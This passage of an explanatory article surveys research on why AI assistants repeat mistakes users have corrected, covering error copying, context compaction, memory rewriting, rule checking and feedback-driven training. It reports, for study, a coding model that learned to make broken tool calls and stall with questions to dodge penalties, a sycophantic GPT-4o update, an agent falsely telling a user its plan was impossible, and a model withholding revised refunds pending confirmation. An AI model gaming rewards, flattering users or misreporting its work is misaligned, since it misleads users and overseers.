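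- **Meaning** = log P(call, given the call and the error message) − log P(call, given the call and a neutral message)

For the largest model, copying added 11.67 of the total 13.91 nats, and the meaning of the error message added the other 2.24. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but copying had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. For one model, the message lowered the log-probability of the failed code by 0.67 nats, while copying raised it by 71.

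This explains why better error messages hardly helped. Neither a longer message that named the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Quoting the failed call again in the error message made repetition more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model, with half a billion parameters, work through 24 office tasks on its own.

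| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Keep it, but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt did worst because it gave the model the same text it had before the mistake. The model always chose the most probable token, so it made the same call again. Less repetition didn't bring more success. The instruction not to repeat calls came with the highest success rate, although its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. With only one weak model and 24 tasks, the results are better evidence about copying than about how to build a good agent.

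### Do stronger models still copy their mistakes?

The models in Gumaan's study are tiny by current standards, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones. Within one family, it fell from 1.21 nats per token in the smallest model to 0.71 in the largest. A line fitted to all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion. Gumaan gives the 38 billion figure mainly to warn against relying on it, and leaves open whether the effect occurs in leading models.

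In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B, in a text-based household simulation. They inserted failed actions into the model's history without changing the simulated house. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting the same amount of neutral text did. Unlike in Gumaan's test, deleting failed actions raised the success rate, though it also shortened the history.

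The same paper reports that GPT-5 solved 90.9% of maths problems when its code ran without errors and 61.5% when at least one error occurred. That comparison can't show that the errors caused the failures, because harder problems produce more of both.

There is more direct evidence that stronger models copy wrong answers when nobody corrects them. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put mistakes into conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and performance dropped by 38% in maths and 40% in coding. The user in these conversations never objected, so the test doesn't show how much a correction would have helped.

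Failure messages don't always stop a model from repeating an action. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash often reissued a tool call with identical arguments after the call had failed or returned nothing. On two question-answering tasks, it repeated a call in 30–45% of cases when it planned one step at a time, compared with 1.9% on one task and 5.9% on the other when it planned the whole sequence in advance.

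Reasoning before answering may help more than size does. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became more likely to make mistakes when their history contained earlier ones, and larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned first did not have this problem, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Many current assistants reason first, so Gumaan's figures probably overstate the problem for them.

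### Do stronger models revise more reliably?

Newer models seem to handle a simple change of mind fairly well. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned standard test questions into conversations in which the user first gave a wrong detail and later replaced it. After two such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 97% in maths and from 80% to 77% in database queries. In software repair, where the agent had already worked on the code before the user changed a detail, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 86% to 90%, while the older GPT-5.1's fell from 72% to 62%. GPT-5.5's gain amounts to only two of the 50 repair tasks, but the result gives no sign that its earlier code made the revision harder.

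Accuracy fell further when the user both corrected the assistant and switched tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy in maths dropped to 84.5% in these conversations, and switching alone accounted for most of that drop. The consultant might correct the currency, move on to a cover letter and then ask for the price table, which would be a harder test than asking for a new draft right after the correction.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of a user changing a request. In one example, a user buying four bags proposes two instead and then confirms the change. Across eight models, accuracy was 5.55 points lower than in the same conversation without the change. It was 4.43 points lower when the user only asked a couple of clarifying questions, so most of the loss came from the extra discussion and only about one point from the change.

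Some of the errors seemed to occur because the model was still following the old requirement, which appeared in 31% of the answers that were wrong after the change but right without it. The effect of the change also varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5 did about a point better with the change than without it, while GPT-5.6 Luna did about three points worse.

The coding results in this study look very different from Meta's, at least for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93% with or without the change, but the user was only renaming a function, which is about the most superficial change one can make to a program. Even so, 3.7-Flash fell from 99% to 44%.

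Strong models do worse when they have to work out for themselves that an earlier answer no longer holds. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos as new clues arrived. When a clue ruled out their previous answer, four leading commercial models still repeated it 14.7–29.4% of the time, and 14 open models did so 29–65% of the time. A user who says "that's wrong" gives the model more help than a clue does.

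These results suggest that the gap Lin and colleagues found has narrowed for short, explicit corrections. They don't show that it has closed for changes that affect the structure of a long document or program, because most of the newer tests replace a single number, name or condition. None of them uses a newer model to repeat Meta's comparison of acknowledgement with revision.

A user can also make revision easier by restating the whole request. When Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a full and accurate statement of the user's current request at every turn, its accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%. Accuracy was 80% when the request came in a single message. The consultant could do something similar by opening a new chat and asking for the report in euros from the start. The new chat wouldn't contain the dollar draft, but it would also lack anything useful the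 assistant had learned in the old one.

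## Why do corrected mistakes come back in later sessions?

If a later report uses dollars again, the assistant may have failed at any stage from storing the consultant's rule about euros to following it, and the report alone doesn't show which.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days. PAIR was supposed to remember personal details and corrections between sessions. In interviews, nine participants described corrections that didn't last or said they had eventually stopped correcting it, while six said it had incorporated their feedback. One participant said PAIR responded well to a clarification at the time, but "later it would forget again". Another saw an improvement only after making the same correction two or three times. A third corrected PAIR for treating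 an event from three days earlier as current, but it kept doing so.

The figure of nine includes both people whose corrections disappeared and people who gave up, and interviews can't show where PAIR lost a correction. Other studies have looked at the possible causes one at a time.

### The correction never became a note

Some corrections don't get stored, even by a system built to store them. Zhou and colleagues developed TellOnce, an add-on for coding agents that turns users' corrections into lasting rules. They tested it on 192 instructions based on 24 behaviours from real correction logs. Of the 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules, TellOnce accepted 113. It correctly ignored all 48 that applied only to the current task and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied.

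An assistant can accept a correction and still save an inaccurate note of it. Two independent judges agreed that TellOnce had kept the intended behaviour, scope and conditions of 105 of the 120 lasting corrections. The other 15 either went missing or, according to at least one judge, changed their meaning. The researchers wrote these corrections to a fixed design, and users' passing remarks are probably harder to interpret.

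Assistants seem especially likely to lose the scope of a correction. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents had stored after going through past conversations. When one of them, OpenJarvis, stored a proposal that applied only in certain situations, it kept the restriction in just 4–11% of cases. If an assistant lost the restriction on the consultant's rule, it might put an internal budget in euros, and a complaint about the budget might then make it go back to dollars everywhere.

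### Compaction drops the correction

A correction can carry over between tasks in one long session without any stored memory, but it has to survive compaction if the context fills up. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one loss from compaction in detail. A user, played by another model, asked a coding agent why text copied from the terminal had stray line breaks and spaces, and wanted an ordinary extension to fix it. The agent chose an approach, but its context filled up and the program compacted it before the agent had built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its earlier approach was impossible.

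The researchers reran the session many times from the moment before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. The researchers then tried three compaction methods, with 35 runs each. Their own method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible prose word for word. The agent kept to its plan about twice as often with this method as with the program's standard summary or a popular alternative.

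Here the agent lost its own decision, which it had stated only in its reasoning. The standard summariser doesn't receive that reasoning. It does receive users' corrections, but it rewords them or leaves them out. Woolford and Suzuki also cite research in which agents lost instructions about how to work and what to avoid much more often than they lost the description of what to build. Many corrections are instructions of this kind, so they may be among the first things lost.

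In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how compressing an agent's history affects its work, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve leading models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best compressor, Claude Opus 5. The test was strict because the agent could take no more actions than the original run had needed, which left it little room to recover.

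The results depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In coding, success rose from 64.0% when compaction came early to 86.1% when it came late, because more of the work was already in the files. In web research, where the findings existed only in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. Similarly, if the consultant's correction has already changed a template, compaction won't change it back, but it can lose a rule for future reports that hasn't been saved outside the conversation.

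### A bigger context window doesn't fix this

A larger context window delays compaction, but the longer history also hurts performance. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work through up to 40 software tasks in one session. With a 200,000-token window, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started each task afresh. With a million tokens, both did worse than when starting afresh, and DeepSeek v4 Pro, which was already struggling, got even worse.

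Long sessions also made the agents less consistent. GPT-5.4's average success on the software tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. If assistants are similarly inconsistent in following corrections, a user might see a correction work in one session and fail in a later one, even though what the assistant has stored hasn't changed.

In the same study, agents working as personal assistants saved small scripts and reused them in later tasks. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so it missed any contacts after that. Agents succeeded in 77.2% of tasks when they used scripts with a fixed limit and in 86.7% when they used scripts that checked they had fetched everything, though some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. Nobody corrected the agents in this experiment, but a corrected mistake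 could return in the same way. A user might point out a missing contact and get a complete list, but if the saved script isn't fixed too, it will produce another incomplete list when the agent reuses it the next week.

### Rewriting the notes brings the mistake back

Many systems have a model rewrite its notes as new information arrives, and a rewrite can bring back an error that an earlier one corrected. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent in a house was in the kitchen, but its notes placed it in the bathroom. One rewrite corrected the room, and a later one made it wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved. The notes also wrongly listed an empty pot as containing an unknown substance, and the rewrite that corrected the room didn't fix this.

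Rewriting memory can also drop feedback quickly. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that overwrite their memory with agents that only add to it. Two steps after a website rejected an action, the overwriting agents' notes still mentioned the rejection in 25.6% of runs. After five steps, they mentioned it in under 1%. The overwriting agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agents that only added notes.

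The damage can build up over many rewrites. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that turn their experience into written lessons and keep revising them. In one test, GPT-5.4 failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory, even though its lessons were drawn from correct solutions. Zhang's summary of the work, *Useful memories become faulty*, reports that an agent that kept selected raw records did at least as well as every version that rewrote them.

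### The notes keep the answer and lose the working

Suppose an assistant's notes say that a stationery order came to $55. The order was for seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, but the assistant had wrongly calculated $27 for all nine pens. The correct total is $46. If the notes contain only the total and a user later says that the cost of the pens was wrong, the assistant has nothing to recalculate from.

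In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested eight models on problems like this, with corrections that located the error without giving the answer. Four repeated the wrong total when it was in their notes but declined to answer when they had no notes, so a partial memory was worse for them than an empty one. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases. But when a required field gave them no way to decline, they entered the wrong total 72–100% of the time if it was in their notes, and never if the notes were empty.

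Kwon found that storing the prices and quantities without the total helps and takes no more space. With one added instruction to write notes this way, a weak model produced notes that allowed a successful correction 49–88% of the time, and a leading model's notes allowed one every time. The method stops working when the source material is too long to fit in the notes. Users can also avoid much of the problem by stating the right answer in their correction, as people usually do.

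### The old version is still there

A corrected mistake can come back when a system stores the correction but also keeps the note it was meant to replace. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that Hermes Agent still had the outdated value in 27–47% of cases after a user revised it. Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations, is supposed to overwrite old facts with new ones. *MoM* (2026) reports that it did so for only 8.6% of the changes in a test with long streams of changing facts, though Mem0's designers intended it for ordinary conversations.

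*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests what agents do after such a revision. For example, a user and an agent might agree on a refund in one session and change the amount in another. In a later session, the agent must pay the latest amount without a reminder.

| How the system kept past information | Success when the fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Searched its records of earlier sessions | 30–95% |
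| Overwrote each stored fact | 70–100% |
| Had a model rewrite a summary after each session | 80–100% |

The ranges cover three models and three kinds of work. The search did worst because it returned the old and new amounts together, with nothing to show which came later. Adding search to the store that overwrites old facts gave worse results than using the store alone, because the search brought the old amounts back. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only on customer support, showed the same pattern, succeeding 75% of the time with search and 100% with each of the other two methods.

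These results favour rewriting, although it did badly in the studies of repeated revision. The difference may be due to length, since Mishra and Mishra's histories had only about five sessions each, which gave a rewritten summary few chances to go wrong. Rewriting is good at keeping the latest version of a single fact, but it seems to lose details over many rounds.

### When an old memory is worse than none

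An agent that keeps every note can do worse than one that keeps none. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to choose the right tool for a task. One tool worked for a while, and the agent stored that experience. Then the right choice changed without warning. A second version of the test used real files, and a third used user preferences that reversed. The table gives success rates after the change.

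| Test | No memory | Notes only added | Contradicted notes withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Choosing a tool, with real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

The paper expresses the condition for harm as a simple inequality. Let ξ be the probability that the old note reaches the agent, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from whatever in the memory is still true. Memory does more harm than good when

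ξη > b

For example, if the old note turned up 60% of the time and the agent followed it in half of those cases, the loss would be 30 percentage points, and the rest of the memory would have to make up for it.

To withdraw notes, the system gave each one a subject and a value, such as "currency in client reports" and "dollars". When new evidence about the same subject repeatedly contradicted the value, the system moved the note to an archive, where people could inspect it but the agent no longer received it. This took a few failures, which would annoy a user who had already stated the correction clearly. The system also needs to recognise when two notes concern the same subject, which isn't always obvious from people's remarks.

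Having newer notes override older ones didn't help in the tool tests, because the system stored only successful choices. The old tool kept failing, but the agent had no new success to override the old note. An assistant that remembers what worked but not what the user objected to would have the same weakness.

These three tests used simple programs in place of language models, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to real assistants. Even a good memory may add little, since the best memory in the preference test did no better than none over the whole test, including the periods before and after the reversal. But the same study also tested changing facts with a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which answered 58.3% of questions correctly when the notes only accumulated and 89.0% when new facts replaced old ones. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded at a navigation task 14.4%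 of the time with an outdated memory of the surroundings and 28.8% of the time with no memory. GPT-4o is an old model now, but models from the Claude and Qwen families also did just as well, or were safer, without the outdated memory.

Replacing the old note may leave behind conclusions the assistant drew from it. If the consultant's assistant had noted dollar prices and then inferred in a second note that reports need American sales tax, correcting the first note wouldn't change the second. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this on 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when the system corrected a fact but kept an outdated conclusion based on it, and 99.6% when it also removed the conclusion.

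A user may report a change without mentioning the saved note it contradicts. For example, a consultant who moves from New York to Lisbon may never say that the old rule about dollars no longer applies. *STALE* (2026) contains 400 scenarios with this kind of conflict. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), Mem0 correctly resolved 10.3% of them, while a model with the whole history in its context resolved 55.7%. Questions that assumed the outdated fact was still true, such as a request to convert "my usual dollar prices", also easily misled models.

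### The search missed it, or the model ignored it

If the right note exists and nothing contradicts it, either the system didn't give the note to the model, or the model had it and didn't follow it. For their TellOnce paper, Zhou and colleagues designed a diagnostic that distinguishes these two failures.

They started with 32 transcripts, each roughly a million tokens long, of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which they could match a correction with behaviour that violated it. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks, removed the user's preference from each request, and wrote 29 checks to see whether the agent followed the preference anyway. One preference was to delete temporary debugging files before finishing, because the user had complained that the agent had left them behind "again".

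Six models did the tasks with different kinds of help. The memories and rules came from the other 123 cases, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from the test tasks.

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

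The increase from 42.5% to 54.0% is a rough estimate of how much better retrieval could help, because the researchers also wrote the rules more carefully than Mem0 wrote its memories. Even with the right rules in the context, the agents failed 46% of the checks. This access–compliance gap was larger here than the loss from imperfect retrieval.

The agents did as well with all 29 rules as with only the relevant ones, so irrelevant rules don't seem to have distracted them. Zhou and colleagues describe agents losing track of a preference during a long task, or recognising it but treating it as less important than finishing the task.

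The percentages shouldn't be taken as typical, because all the corrections came from one person and the researchers chose preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble, which are probably harder to follow than most. The final version also changed both the form of the rules and the checking, so the diagnostic alone can't show which one helped.

Mishra and Mishra found a similar gap. In 55 cases where the agent had to use a revised fact, the search had returned the correct latest value, but GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in only 30. The search often returned the old value too, so the model probably confused the two in some of the failures. Their method also missed some cases where the agent had used the latest value in a different format.

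A stronger model may refuse to act on a revised fact that it has read correctly. When Claude Opus 4.8 had full transcripts of the earlier sessions, it completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks with revised facts, while the three models in the main experiment completed all of them. It quoted the revised refund amounts but asked for a supervisor to confirm them before it would pay, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. That may be sensible for a support agent, but a customer could easily mistake it for forgetting.

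ChatGPT's em dashes are probably the best-known example of an ignored correction. Users complained for a long time that it kept using them after being told to stop, even when the request was in their custom instructions. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would now follow a custom instruction not to use them. ChatGPT adds custom instructions to each new conversation, so the earlier failures probably occurred because the model's tendency to use em dashes outweighed the instruction, not because the instruction wasn't stored or retrieved. Altman gave no figures in his post for how often ChatGPT had ignored the instruction before the change or still did after it.

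### How TellOnce turns a correction into a check

If a model can break a rule it already has, it makes sense to check its work before the user sees it. TellOnce does this without changing the model's weights.

When a user sends a message, a helper model checks whether it might contain a correction. If so, the helper reads the recent conversation to identify what the user rejected and what they want in future, and it must support its interpretation with exact quotes from the user's message. "Be detailed this time" doesn't change a lasting preference for short answers, but "from now on, be more detailed" does.

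TellOnce then compares the correction with its existing rules. It can revise or replace a rule, or add a new one if none covers the point. This is meant to keep conflicting notes from piling up. TellOnce removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.

The system then decides how to check the rule. Ordinary code can check a simple rule that applies everywhere, such as a word limit. If a rule needs interpretation, a model checks it using a description of what counts as following or breaking it. If the system can't produce a reliable check, it gives the agent the rule as advice. If the rule is unclear, the system doesn't use it. The consultant's rule would need a model check because it applies only to client reports.

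TellOnce tests each check before using it. The helper writes three to nine examples of work that follows the rule, breaks it or falls outside it. A separate call to the model labels the examples without access to the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if these labels match the intended answers and the check itself gives the right results.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to keep comments that explain why a workaround exists. One file has a comment saying the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. If the agent edits the file and keeps the retry but deletes the reason, the check fails and the agent has to revise its work. A shorter comment that gives the same reason passes. If TellOnce has no record of the original comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as following the rule.

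Checks can run before the agent acts, after it produces a file, and before it replies. The agent gets up to three revision requests per user message, and it can appeal once on the grounds that a check is wrong.

### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole process, from corrections to later behaviour. Three simulated users with different preferences corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze everything the system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. One set of tasks, ClawArena, had scenarios in which information changes over time, and the other involved planning group trips. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences, so lower is better. PGMem is another memory system. The fourth column of figures gives the results when the agents received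 TellOnce's relevant rules without any checking.

| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Trip planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
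| Trip planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Trip planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

Full TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row. In trip planning, most of the improvement came from writing better rules, and checking added at most 2.7 points. In ClawArena, checking reduced violations by another 15–16 points, which suggests that the agents had the rules but weren't following them. Haiku, the weakest at following written rules there, broke a preference on more than two thirds of the questions even with checking.

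The agents got better at following preferences, but their task scores stayed roughly level with those of the other systems. TellOnce also uses extra computation to learn, select and check rules, and the researchers didn't give the other systems the same amount.

The full system's results may be inflated because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, checked the agents' work as they went along and later judged whether they had broken a preference. An agent that revises its work until it passes GPT-6 Luna's checks has an advantage when GPT-6 Luna is also the judge, even though the judge wasn't told which system had produced each answer. The results for rules as text don't have this problem, and those rules still beat both other memory systems in every row.

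TellOnce helped less with lessons about how to do a task well. It learned from feedback on 60 software tasks and was tested on 49 others. On those 49, the average quality score before the user gave any new feedback rose from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Advice about one bug may not help with the next, whereas a preference such as deleting debugging files applies to many tasks in much the same way.

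The main experiments also don't show how well TellOnce handles users who keep changing their minds. Zhou and colleagues tested its rule updates mostly on short, controlled examples, but in other systems outdated notes cause more trouble as the history gets longer.

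## Does feedback from users ever change the model itself?

Stored memory and checks like TellOnce's don't change a model's weights. Feedback can change them only if the developer uses it to train another version of the model. A user generally can't tell whether this has happened, because the developer mixes their feedback with everyone else's and makes many other changes at the same time.

### What happens after a thumbs-down

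Suppose the consultant gets another report in dollars and clicks the thumbs-down button. The click doesn't change the model that wrote the report. It sends the rating and the conversation to the developer, who may later use them for training.

When a user rates a conversation, OpenAI may train on all of it, even if the user has opted out of training, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may use it for research or training after removing the link to the user's ID. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, specially trained teams review the feedback, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

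A typed complaint is part of the chat, so the user's settings determine whether the developer can train on it. OpenAI may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, while Anthropic asks individuals to choose. Both companies exclude business accounts by default, although Anthropic may train on a business conversation that someone rates. If the consultant has a business account and types the rule about euros without rating the conversation, the developer probably never trains on it.

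Developers also filter and rework what they collect. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers read some chats, judge whether the replies were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and suggest better ones. A reviewer might rewrite the consultant's report in euros, or decide that the currency was a personal preference and leave the report unchanged.

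### From ratings to a new version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. It takes a model already trained on general data and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response.

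A thumbs-down can contribute to those scores, but at most it makes some kinds of response slightly less likely for everyone. It doesn't add a rule about euros. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into a single model, evaluates it and tries it on a small number of users before releasing it.

The coding company Cursor has a much faster process. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights and checks the result for regressions. Cursor can release a new version this way as often as every five hours. But the signal is noisy, and the company needs large batches of data to make progress. The consultant's sentence about euros is roughly ten tokens long, which is one hundred-millionth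 of a billion tokens, and many other users would be happy with dollars.

Cursor can measure the combined effect of feedback from many users. When it compared versions of Composer on real users, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The most direct way to isolate one person's contribution would be to retrain the model without that person's data, but the difference would probably be too small to detect.

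A model can draw fewer complaints without doing better work. Cursor's Composer model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken calls and so never penalised them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training.

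### Which feedback is worth learning from?

A general model shouldn't learn every correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected negative feedback from real chats and had a model judge whether each piece should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% should. Feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone includes, for example, a user asking for a pasta recipe and later saying it should be vegan. The euro rule would presumably fail this test too, so a careful developer would leave it out of general training however clearly the consultant had stated it.

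The researchers then tested whether feedback contains anything that a model can't work out alone. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, such as swapping a cause with its effect. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the flawed answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

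| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A developer who receives a thumbs-down without a comment learns only that something is wrong. This kind of feedback helped both Gemini and Qwen a little, but a full correction helped about three times as much. With feedback from real users, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, although the automated judge agreed only weakly with human checks on those cases.

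Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results measure how much information feedback contains, not how much a model would learn from it. But they found a reason developers might undervalue feedback. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error only when it had feedback, a stronger model comparing the two revisions failed to prefer the corrected one 45.4% of the time. With real feedback, it failed 66% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge to select training data could discard the corrections that would improve the model most.

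### A model that learns from one user

When a model has only one user, that user's feedback isn't diluted by anyone else's. Kongsilp (2026) simulated this in *Learning through Discernment*, using Qwen3 models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main tests, a model attempted 30 tasks a day in an artificial online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Every night, the system trained the model on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones.

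Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some lasting a year. The table gives average scores out of 100 on new shopping tasks after 14 days.

| What chose the lessons | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |
| The model's judgment of its own work | 27 |
| The model's judgment, with the user's reaction | 23 |
| The true outcome | 63 |

The models that judged themselves did much better after one week than they did later, averaging 55 without the user's reaction and 45 with it. In a year-long run, models that judged themselves with the user's reaction peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes ended at 61.

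Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read the user's request and reaction but not the model's work. The judge sometimes mistook politeness for approval, as when a simulated user who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and it scored this as full approval. Three of five models trained on failures like this on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. If the consultant writes "Thanks, I'll fix the currency myself", a system that makes the same mistake would train the model to use dollars again.

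A later version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. With this version, four of five models scored 53–60 after two weeks but fell to 9–22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't seem to explain the decline. Clear approval was so rare that the models got only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp hasn't established that this caused the decline.

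Users can also approve of failures that they can't see. In a customer-service test, customers had no access to the company's database. In 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. The larger of the two models went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in 30 days. Training only on real successes also lowered its overall score, to 13%. It got better at airline tasks, which supplied most of the training examples, and much worse at phone support, which it never practised.

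These models are tiny, the users were simulated, and in the shop the models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. Larger models may judge their own work better, but a customer's thanks still wouldn't show them whether the agent had changed the right booking.

### When approval rewards flattery

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

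The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so their ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

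OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it came partly from training the model to please them.

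People sometimes give a thumbs-down to correct replies. If a user insists on a wrong exchange rate and gives a thumbs-down when the assistant disagrees, training on that rating can teach the next model to give in.

### When a new model breaks an old habit

A new version of the model can also repeat a mistake that the user has already corrected, even though the stored note about it hasn't changed. The old model may have followed the note about euros reliably, but the new one may follow it less reliably because its weights are different.

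Updates often make some answers worse while improving the average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models failed 24.7–29.3% of the questions that the older models had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figure was 2.6–23.6%. The older models answered fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

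The losses look smaller in commercial models, though they varied a lot with the wording of the prompt in one study. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant search results are. Of the judgments Gemini 2.5 Flash got right, version 3.5 got 4.8% wrong with one prompt and 11.5% wrong with another. Between versions 3.7 and 3.8, the loss was 2.3% with the first prompt.

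Some of these changes may be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which the same version of a GPT model gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) put each of 900 questions to successive GPT models 50 times to separate real losses from this noise. A consultant who sees one report in dollars after an update can't tell whether it reflects a real loss or chance.

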